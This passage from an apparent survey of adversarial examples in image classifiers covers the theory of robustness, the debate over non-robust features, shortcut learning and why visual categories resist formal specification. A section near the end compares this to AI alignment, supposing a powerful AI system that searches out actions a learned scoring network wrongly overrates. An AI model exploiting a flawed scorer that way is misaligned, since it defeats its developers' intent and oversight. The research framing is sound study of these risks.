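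The theorem is also of little use for L∞ distance, the measure in the usual 8/255 benchmark. Shafahi and colleagues note that the L∞ bound is nearly the same as the L2 bound, so it usually guarantees nothing for changes smaller than the full brightness range. They found sets that nearly match the bound, so a better proof would not improve it much.

Tanay and Griffin's experiments with enlarged digits had already suggested that extra dimensions do not reduce robustness by themselves. Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier stays exactly as robust per pixel when each pixel is replaced by a block of identical ones. The variety of the images seems to matter more. CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 numbers and digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136, yet networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, even after training on adversarial examples.

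### Images from a smooth generator

A natural reply to the cube theorem is that real images lie on a thin surface inside the cube. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, allow for this by assuming that a generator g produces every image from a list z of d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. One can think of the numbers as controlling things like lighting and pose. The generator must be smooth, meaning that if z moves by some distance, the image moves by at most L times that distance.

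Concentration of measure then applies to the lists z, and smoothness extends the result to the images. If no class accounts for more than half of the images, at least 80% of them have a perturbation of L2 size 2L or less that changes the classifier's answer. Suppose images are scaled to have the same average length as z, which is about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of 2L is then about 20% of an image's length when d is 100, and 2% when d is 10,000. The generator could also have produced the altered image, so it is not an unnatural input.

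The same reasoning gives a theoretical basis for transfer. Two classifiers that seldom disagree on ordinary images must share many of their adversarial perturbations.

The assumption could fail for real images if the generator needs only a few numbers or is not smooth, for instance if it jumps from cats to dogs with nothing in between. For a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a quarter of images must have an adversarial perturbation no larger than 10% of the image's length. The corresponding figure for real networks was 0.02% without special training and 0.2% for one trained on adversarial examples. The bound may be loose, but as it stands, the geometric argument does not explain why even the more robust network's figure is 50 times smaller than the bound.

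### Small, well-separated classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class fits almost entirely into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This condition is not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small region. If the classes occupy small regions that are far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. This does not contradict the earlier theorems, which place meaningful limits on robustness only when the classes are more spread out.

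Distances between real images suggest that the classes are well separated. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared images with different labels in four datasets. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two such images are 0.212 (54/255) apart in L∞ distance, almost seven times the usual attack radius. In every dataset, the gap was at least three times the attack radius after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

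They then proved that such gaps are enough for perfect robustness. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. A change of size r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. If the gap between classes in CIFAR-10 held for all images of those classes, r would be 27/255.

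This classifier measures distance to the complete set of cat pictures, which nobody has. A collection of 50,000 training images is a very sparse sample of that set, and a new photograph of a cat may be far from all of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness beyond the sampled images. The proof shows that high dimension need not prevent robustness, but it gives no method for finding the robust classifier.

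### Networks with random weights

Other researchers have studied whether networks are sensitive even before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) examines convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. "Most" in the title refers to random choices of weights. The image is fixed, and each weight is drawn from a bell curve, as is usual before training. The sign of the network's single output determines which of two classes it chooses.

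They proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step changes the network's answer. For an image x with n numbers, most of them well away from zero, the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. For a standard ImageNet input, ‖x‖/√n is about 0.26% of the image's length, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. A step of this order is essentially the smallest possible, because even a random linear classifier's answer takes a step of that order to change.

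A simplified version of the proof, which follows the slope continuously, combines three facts that hold with high probability:

1. The output is no larger in size than some constant a.
2. The gradient at the image has a length of at least C, another constant.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope therefore stays at 2C/3 or more throughout that region. If the output is positive, moving downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers it by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. The output was at most a to begin with, so it becomes negative. Most of the technical work is in showing that a random convolutional layer cannot stretch its input very much, which keeps the gradient steady.

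The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers that do not widen too much from one to the next. It also requires smooth activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers). This excludes the popular ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect similar methods to work for it. An earlier paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), needed larger perturbations and did not show how to find them.

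An untrained network has not learned to give correct answers, so this result is about sensitivity. It shows that networks with these designs are normally sensitive before training, and that training would have to remove that sensitivity. The proof does not address whether training does so. Other researchers have proved that adversarial examples exist in some trained networks, but only ones with two layers.

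### The same pictures at higher resolution

Datasets with larger images usually also contain different subjects, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of dimension. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this problem by shrinking the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 dishes, and synthetic pictures to be classified by which of ten AI image generators made them. They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without defences, and searched for the smallest changes to the pictures that would make the networks misclassify them.

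Networks became easier to fool as image resolution rose. The researchers measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this measure fell between the smallest and largest sizes by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the synthetic pictures. For food, the typical change fell from about 4.5 steps out of 255 to about 1.9.

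The cube theorem does not explain the trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated each class's volume by fitting the smallest box around its images, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. The volumes shrank at least exponentially as resolution increased, so the theorem guaranteed nothing for perturbations of the size that worked. The estimates are rough because the team created up to 100 altered copies of each original to get enough images, and at the largest image size had barely more images per class than dimensions, which probably made the boxes too thin. But the boxes would have to be enormously larger for the theorem to be informative.

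The size of the effect supports the same conclusion. The largest pictures have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the cube theorem's limit on the squared change would fall 39-fold if U stayed fixed. The best achievable robustness per pixel would not fall at all if the extra pixels merely repeated their neighbours. The measured drops lie between these two predictions. The number of inputs cannot be the whole cause either, because the networks built on CLIP resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and still became easier to fool. Finer detail may give networks more weak cues to rely on, which would fit the especially large drop on the synthetic pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open.

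They also extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks. If every class fills at least a share V of the cube, forcing a chosen answer adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the L2 distance, regardless of dimension. For 1,000 equal classes that is 1.5, or about one step on the 0–255 scale for each number in a standard ImageNet input. The theorem needs the same doubtful assumption about density, but targeted attacks also needed fairly small changes in the experiments. On food pictures, they needed 3.6 times the squared change of untargeted attacks at the lowest resolution and 2.6 times at the highest. The ratio also fell for seeds, but for the synthetic pictures it dipped and then rose to 3.9.

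### Every classifier has a boundary

Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, argue that the instability comes from classification itself. If a classifier must give one of two labels to every point in a connected space, and uses both, some points must have neighbours with the other label. For example, if a photograph of a sloth gradually fades into one of a race car, the label has to switch somewhere, and the images just before and after the switch can be arbitrarily similar.

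This is true, but it doesn't establish where the switch happens. Halfway through the fade, the picture is a double exposure, and a classifier can reasonably be unsure about it. But a clear photograph of a sloth can also be within 2/255 of the boundary, which is surprising. The two spheres show that a boundary need not be close to the data. A perfect classifier can place it midway between the spheres, 0.15 from every data point. Turnbull and Čevora themselves accept that unstable points matter little if they are rare.

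They also argue that higher resolution makes the problem smaller, because the volume around any given unstable image and its shifted or rotated copies shrinks towards zero. The 2026 measurements found the opposite trend. The shrinking volume doesn't show that the problem gets smaller, because a boundary contains far more points than one image and its copies, and an attacker does not pick points at random.

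### The test of human vision

A person looking at a photograph handles the same high-dimensional input as a network, and the theorems that cover every classifier also cover people. People have decision boundaries too. Turnbull and Čevora give the example of pictures in which it is hard to tell a dog from a muffin. Unlike the sloth, however, those pictures are ambiguous at a glance.

People also mislabel some images, so if photographs were spread out as evenly as the points on Gilmer's spheres, almost every clear photograph would be a small change away from one that people mislabel. Nobody has found such errors in people on the scale seen in networks. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude from their theorem that if people are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large number of inputs. Pal and colleagues also treat human vision as evidence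 that natural images occupy small regions. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry" rather than a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

The comparison may somewhat overestimate human robustness. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's answer, so researchers have attacked networks far more effectively than they have attacked people, and experiments on people can only partly make up for this. Even so, the gaps between classes and the distance between real networks and the theoretical limits both suggest that much better classifiers are possible. High dimension makes small errors easy to exploit, but the evidence suggests that those errors lie so close to ordinary photographs mainly because of what networks learn.

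## Whether networks learn the concepts people intend

A network learns only from labelled pictures, so any pattern that goes with the label "cat" can help lower its loss, including patterns nobody would consider part of being a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from such patterns. On their account, ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, networks learn to rely on them, and a small perturbation can reverse them.

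### Robust and non-robust features

Take two classes, with y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it averages zero and has a variance of one. It might measure how furry the picture looks. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y·f(x) over all images is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

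average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose one feature is exactly +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.1. The attack reduces its usefulness from 1 to 0.9. A fainter pattern might have a usefulness of 0.3, but an attacker can shift it by up to 0.5. Its usefulness under attack is −0.2, which means it points to the wrong class, so it is called a non-robust feature. Ordinary training ignores this difference in robustness because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the labels of unaltered images.

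Ilyas and colleagues worked out the consequences exactly for two classes of normally distributed points. When the coordinates vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its class average divided by its variance. Suppose the first number in each input averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The weights are then 1 and 400. A typical cat scores 1 + 4 = 5, and lowering its second number by 0.02 reduces the score to −3, so the classifier labels it "dog".

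This resembles the tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described, but in the earlier example the second number was worthless, and a classifier could have ignored it without losing accuracy. Here the second number is the better clue, giving 98% accuracy by itself, while the first gives 84%. A classifier that ignores the fragile second number is much harder to fool but much less accurate. Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict, since Ilyas and colleagues also give an example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training fails to find it.

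### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and picked a random target class for each training image. They then perturbed each image until the network classified it as the target class, and changed the label to match, so a picture that still looks like a dog might be labeled "ship". The perturbation had an L2 size of at most 0.5, which is typically about two steps out of 255 for each color value.

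They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad groups, such as "dog" and "bird", accuracy was 87.9%. The perturbations therefore did more than exploit quirks of the first network, since the second network learned from them how to classify real photographs.

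Even with random labels, a new network could learn from visible features. An attack towards "ship" may also add a very faint trace of a ship's visible appearance, and the network could learn from that trace because the visible content is otherwise unrelated to the labels. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that this happens. A linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features still reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label pictures.

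A second training set closes the loophole. Each image is perturbed toward the next class in the list and given that label, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". A network that relied on the visible content would therefore call real cats deer. A network trained on this set classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. Goh's linear classifier got 6.8% with this set, below chance, and he concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy. When Ilyas and colleagues built the set the same way but attacked a network trained to resist perturbations, accuracy fell to 5.8%.

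They also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted it until a robust network's last internal layer responded to both images in the same way. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. In principle, only the features that the robust network used were still associated with the label. They made a comparison set in the same way from an ordinary network, then trained new networks on each set without any defence against adversarial examples.

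| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller radius. The data therefore affect robustness, although much of the robustness did not carry over.

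### Bugs as well as features

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on this work in August 2019. In the most important, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained in the same way from different random weights, to keep giving the correct answer. At a radius of 8/255, his images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as projected gradient descent (PGD) did. A freshly trained network gave the intended wrong answer for only 0.8% of his images, against 52.1% of those made with PGD.

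He then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A new network trained on PGD images classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. One trained on his own images classified only 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, as would be expected if it had learned to associate the visible content with the shifted labels. A network can therefore have weaknesses that don't correspond to anything in the data, and the method of attack determines which kind it finds.

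Such bugs can arise even when the classes are very easy to separate. Nakkiran made images that were almost entirely black or white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With pixel values ranging from −1 to 1, a simple rule still classifies these images correctly after changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels apparently moved the decision boundary closer to ordinary images.

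Nakkiran also calls the formal definition of non-robust features vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define another function that agrees with it on every real image but behaves wildly everywhere else. That function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features under this definition. Goh made a related point in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) by combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one.

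The experiments are stronger than the definition here. An attack on Goh's combined feature would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on the shifted-label set would learn to associate it with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary photographs. The networks actually trained on that set did well on them.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had meant that fixing bugs would not be enough as long as networks also rely on fragile features, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They added that Nakkiran's images support the link between features and transfer, since networks trained on the perturbations that failed to transfer did not learn to classify ordinary images. Despite the original paper's title, the two sides agree on nearly everything of substance.

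Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on a completely mislabelled set of images without adversarial perturbations, and it still did well on the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. If it labels a horse in a field "frog", a second network trained on such mistakes learns that green means frog, which is often right. The mistakes of a fairly good classifier carry information about the features it uses.

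### Later tests

Later work has tested both halves of the evidence, and the results from the mislabelled pictures have held up better than those from the rebuilt ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the first experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the random-label method to five sets of medical images and reached the conclusion in its title.

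Crawford and colleagues also estimated how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights, then scored each perturbation by how much it changed the copies' outputs. A score of 1 means it changed them about as much as substituting a real picture of the target class would. A score near 0 means the outputs barely changed, so the perturbation probably exploits a bug in one network. At a radius of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. At the customary 8/255, only 0.2% did.

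Attackers who use standard methods at that radius therefore almost always change patterns that several networks share. The measure cannot fully separate a shared feature from a shared bug, because the copies have the same design and training data, but a second test provides supporting evidence. Random flips, crops and small rotations restored the correct answer for 86% of images built to fool one network alone, while 95% of ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label.

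Crawford and colleagues trained a network on the rebuilt "robust" CIFAR-10 images and attacked it at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 2.0%, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had already found limited robustness under AutoAttack, and doubted whether real datasets contain robust features that anyone can extract. Crawford and colleagues think the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, because a network's robust features are partly made of fragile ones. When they used their new network to rebuild the images a second time, the results resembled those made from an ordinary network, so the new network had apparently gone back to fragile patterns.

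Li and colleagues also question how real the non-robust features are. They trained networks without labels, for example to fill in hidden parts of an image or remove noise from it, and then fitted a linear classifier to what the networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, images rebuilt from a robust network gave at least 79% of the original images' accuracy with every training method, while images rebuilt from an ordinary network gave as little as 31%. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in the training images to trigger a certain label.

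A pattern can help predict the label "cat" but be little help in filling in a missing patch of fur. The result shows that non-robust features carry less general information about pictures than visible features do. It is consistent with the findings that classifiers trained on labels rely on non-robust features and that these features help on new photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because human eyes are not sharp enough, or because people cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. On that view, the network has learned something true about photographs of cats, but it differs from what people mean by "cat".

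### Texture, shape and other shortcuts

Non-robust features are one kind of shortcut, a rule that works on the training and test pictures but differs from the one people had in mind. Many shortcuts rely on features that people can easily see. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network can do well by looking for grass, and it will fail on a cow at the beach.

In the best-known case, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in 2018 in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet usually named the texture. The networks could apparently recognise many cats without relying much on the shape of a cat's body.

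Larger networks have come closer to the human preference for shape. In 2023 Google's ViT-22B, an image network with 22 billion weights, classified such pictures by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. It is unclear how much of this is due to size, because the network was also trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains. A preference for shape does not make a network robust, because an attacker can perturb shape cues too.

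Accuracy on ordinary photographs reveals little about which rule a network uses, because two systems that are each right 90% of the time may fail on entirely different pictures. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) therefore recommend also checking whether networks and people find the same images hard. After reviewing many such experiments, they call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects.

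Fragile cues also cause mistakes when nobody is attacking. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust version on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The ordinary network was more accurate overall. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of the photographs, and only the robust one was right on another 4.3% (2,140 photographs). The proportions were similar for other network designs.

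Zhang and colleagues think that fine detail misled the ordinary network on many of those 2,140 pictures. When they blurred the pictures by filtering out the finest detail, the network got 31.8% right. But they had selected pictures that this network gets wrong, so its score started at zero and any alteration could only raise it. Some of the improvement may only reflect borderline pictures whose classification changes easily.

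Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail from misclassified pictures onto pictures that both networks recognised, and the wrong label transferred only 0.17% of the time. The misleading cue therefore works only in combination with the rest of its own picture, not as a free-standing pattern. In another test, they trimmed 2% from the edges of the photographs. About a third of the 2,140 were no longer misclassified in this way, but nearly as many others now were. Collecting and correcting the bad pictures would therefore not help much.

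### Perceptual manifolds

These experiments examine a network close to real photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead ask what else in the space of all pixel lists a network would call a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images to which it gives that class with high confidence:

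{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

To draw samples from it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and use gradient ascent to raise the network's confidence in c until it passes 90%. The search works like PGD, but its only limit is that every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1.

They then estimate in how many directions the samples vary, using two measures. The participation ratio starts from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions of variation:

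(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. If one direction has 100 times the variance of each of two others, and the rest have none, the ratio is 1.04.

The second measure is the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds μ for a fraction μ⁻ᵈ of samples. For half the samples, it should therefore exceed 1.41 in two dimensions, but only 1.035 in twenty. The estimate of d is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat large estimates as lower bounds.

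The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks accept exponentially many images that people would reject. They call this exponential misalignment and argue that it causes adversarial examples, because if the set of images a network labels "cat" fills nearly all of the space, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

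Salvatore and colleagues found the same thing in CLIP, which has no fixed classes. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores their match by the angle between them, with 1 as a perfect match. Used as a classifier, it compares a picture with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck" and picks the one with the highest score. With a simple caption, real photographs score about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that scored at least 0.6. For "a photo of a bedroom" and similar captions, the participation ratio was over 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was practically the same for a string of random letters. All the samples looked like noise, although they scored about twice as high as real photographs.

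They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds that were lower in dimension and farther from random noise. A gap remained even for the most robust networks, whose participation ratio was around 250. One network with 71% robust accuracy had ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some of its samples for those classes were recognisable animals. Another network, with 43% robust accuracy, had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, and its samples still looked like noise.

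### A noisy cat is still a cat

The comparison with people is not straightforward, because the figure for networks describes everything that a network accepts, while the figure for people describes only photographs that somebody has taken. People accept many more images than those. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after faint static is added, whichever of its 3,072 numbers the static changes. Nearly every clear photograph of a cat therefore sits inside a small ball of images that people would also call cats. A ball has as many dimensions as the space around it, so the set of images that people accept is, strictly speaking, full-dimensional too.

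Such a ball barely changes the participation ratio. Suppose photographs have a ratio of 10 and a typical spread of 0.25 for each number, which is realistic for CIFAR-10. Adding random noise of up to 8/255 to every number raises the ratio only to 10.1, because the noise adds little variance. A set can therefore have a low ratio and still extend in every direction.

The participation ratio also depends on where the search starts. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, so the ordinary network's 3,060 is what one would expect if the search had hardly changed its starting noise. A comparable test of people would also start from noise and change it gradually until a person confidently saw a cat. Under the same assumptions as before, an even blend of noise and cat photographs has a ratio of about 54, and a blend that is only a quarter cat has a ratio of about 1,100.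 The human figure would therefore depend on how faint a cat people can make out, and it could be far above 10.

Dimension alone does not bring a set close to every image either. Salvatore and colleagues calculate the distance from a random image to an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. If R is the ellipsoid's typical radius, the squared distance is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

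With D = 3,072 and only ten dimensions, the first term is about 510. With all 3,072 dimensions, the first term is zero, but the second is about 468 if the radius is 1. A small full-dimensional set is thus nearly as far away as a ten-dimensional one. A full-dimensional ellipsoid is close only if it is also large, with a radius approaching 23. The difference between networks and people may therefore lie in the size and position of the sets they accept.

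Much of the evidence holds despite this objection. An ordinary network classifies certain images of static as cats with more than 90% confidence, and it is clear without estimating a dimension that people would disagree. Such images also lie very close to almost any random starting point. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from real photographs and found slightly shorter distances, which varied between networks in much the same way. The ranking of the 18 networks doesn't depend on the figure for humans.

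It is less clear that high dimension causes the vulnerability. If a network accepts something close to every starting image, the search stops early and the samples keep the spread of the noise, which produces a high participation ratio. The high dimension may then result from the closeness. The fixed threshold also complicates the ranking. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so a 90% cut-off selects a more extreme set for them than for ordinary networks. Repeating the measurements with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would show how much this matters.

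### From classifiers to AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment. In both cases, a system has to behave well over a vast space of possible inputs, and people can check only a tiny part of it. Researchers have failed for more than a decade to align the perception of AI systems, and Salvatore and colleagues suspect that aligning a system's values will be even harder.

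Other writers on alignment give a more specific warning. Suppose developers train a network to score how good proposed actions are, and it scores virtually every ordinary proposal correctly. If a powerful AI system then searches for the action with the highest score, it may settle on one that the network badly overrates, just as PGD searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Testing the network on ordinary proposals would give little protection, just as random testing missed the errors on the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues.

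Larger networks already resemble people more closely in their choice between shape and texture, but this is only one measure. Attacks on commercial vision-language models in 2026 show that small perturbations still easily mislead much larger systems, which is evidence against the view that the gap will close by itself as networks grow.

Another objection is that people should not be compared with a classifier alone. In unfamiliar situations, people also experiment, reflect and talk to one another, and an AI system that could do the same might catch its own mistakes. The available evidence is not encouraging, since letting GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reason before answering made little difference to how well the attacks by Yuan and colleagues worked. But those models had only one corrupted picture to reason from, and a system that could take a second photograph might do better.

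Some people doubt that anything could precisely learn the boundaries of the important categories. For example, whether a business plan will be profitable may depend on tiny details in a way too intricate to learn. That would make the warning more serious, because a search could find more places where a network's approximation is wrong.

The analogy also has limits in the other direction. An image classifier has no goals, so its mistakes cannot show that an AI system will acquire harmful goals. Nor do they show that a system will search hard enough, against a scoring network that stays fixed enough, to find inputs that the network scores wrongly. The networks in the work on non-robust features did what their training rewarded, which was to use any feature that helped predict the labels, so that work does not show that training failed. This objective differed from what the people who chose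 the labels had in mind, and high scores on new test photographs did not reveal the difference.

Adversarial training narrows the gap between learned and intended concepts for images, because it penalises reliance on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that networks trained this way drop non-robust features because each reversed feature adds to the loss. But the method needs a list of permitted changes and the right answer for every changed input. With photographs, researchers assume that every image in the norm ball around the original keeps the original's label. Nobody has a comparable rule for proposed actions, where a small change in wording can turn a good plan into a disastrous one. Developers could ask people to judge each unusual case, but that is slow and expensive, and people may misjudge the strange proposals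 that a powerful search would find.

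## Why visual categories have no formal specification

Nobody has written a rule that gives the right label for every list of pixel values, so researchers have to assume that a photograph's label holds throughout its norm ball.

In the 2017 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues called writing a formal specification for a visual category hard, "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test". (The Turing test judges a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's.) A year later, Seshia and colleagues said the same of any task that mimics human perception. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (2020), Serrano, Sylla and Warren consider it impossible to specify "correctly classifies pedestrians" in a form that verification tools can use.

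The difficulty comes from the task, not from neural networks. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would also have no specification to check it against.

None of these papers proves that a specification is impossible, and in one sense it is possible. There are finitely many images of a given size, so a table with an answer for each would be a complete specification, though for CIFAR-10 images it would need about 10^7,398 rows. A trained network is a far shorter rule and just as precise, but whether it matches what people mean is the question at issue. The defensible claim is that nobody knows of a description that is short enough to write down and clear enough for people to confirm that it is right.

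### Conditions for being a pedestrian

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows what goes wrong when one tries to specify a visual category. Its example is a function that takes a camera image and returns "yes" if the image contains a pedestrian and "no" otherwise. A condition is sufficient if everything that meets it is a pedestrian, and necessary if every pedestrian meets it. A condition that was both would completely define "pedestrian".

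One proposed sufficient condition for being a pedestrian is being a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. It isn't necessary, because a pedestrian may be sitting in a wheelchair, have lost an arm or have their head hidden behind something. A proposed necessary condition is being less than eight feet tall, which isn't sufficient because most dustbins meet it too.

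Salay and Czarnecki add that the conditions hold only "with high likelihood", and both have exceptions. A shop-window mannequin has all the required parts but is not a person. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, exceeded the height limit at 8 feet 11 inches. Engineers could raise the limit to nine feet and, as Salay and Czarnecki suggest, exclude anything in a shop window. But in a flat image, a person walking past the shop can appear to be in the window, so the rule could exclude them too.

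A definition over pixels is also limited because an image may not contain enough information to determine what it shows. A realistic mannequin and a person standing still could produce exactly the same pixel values, and a function has to give identical inputs the same answer. It would then be wrong about one of them, however well somebody had defined "pedestrian". Similarly, a zoologist might define cats by their ancestry, but a photograph doesn't record ancestry. A specification over pixels could at most capture what people would say on seeing the image, and people sometimes disagree.

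### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki also write their sufficient condition in formal logic. In slightly simplified notation, an image meets it if there are parts l, l′, t, a, a′ and h in the image such that

Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′,

where ∧ means "and". The formula omits the standing posture and leaves the head out of the list of connected parts, so a body with its head lying beside it would qualify. Those slips are easy to fix. The harder problem is that a computer can't check whether Leg(l) is true without a definition of a leg over pixels, and nobody has one of those either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

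Adding detail to a definition doesn't help. One could define a leg as a thigh, a knee, a shin and a foot, but then each of those needs a definition. A program can't measure any of them directly, so the definition eventually has to mention something it can measure, such as "an upright strip at least three times as tall as it is wide, with a sharp edge on each side". Lamp posts fit that description, and a leg under a long coat doesn't. Conditions on pixels are easy to compute, but they don't match the meaning of words like "leg".

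Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a specification language closer to images, such as a wire-frame model of the body. The Deformable Part Model, an existing method, starts from a rough layout of parts that can shift relative to one another and learns the rest from examples. They accept this as a specification because people can understand what it represents. This is a sensible engineering compromise, but proving that a network satisfies such a specification would show only that it agrees with another model partly learned from examples.

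### Definitions, family resemblance and prototypes

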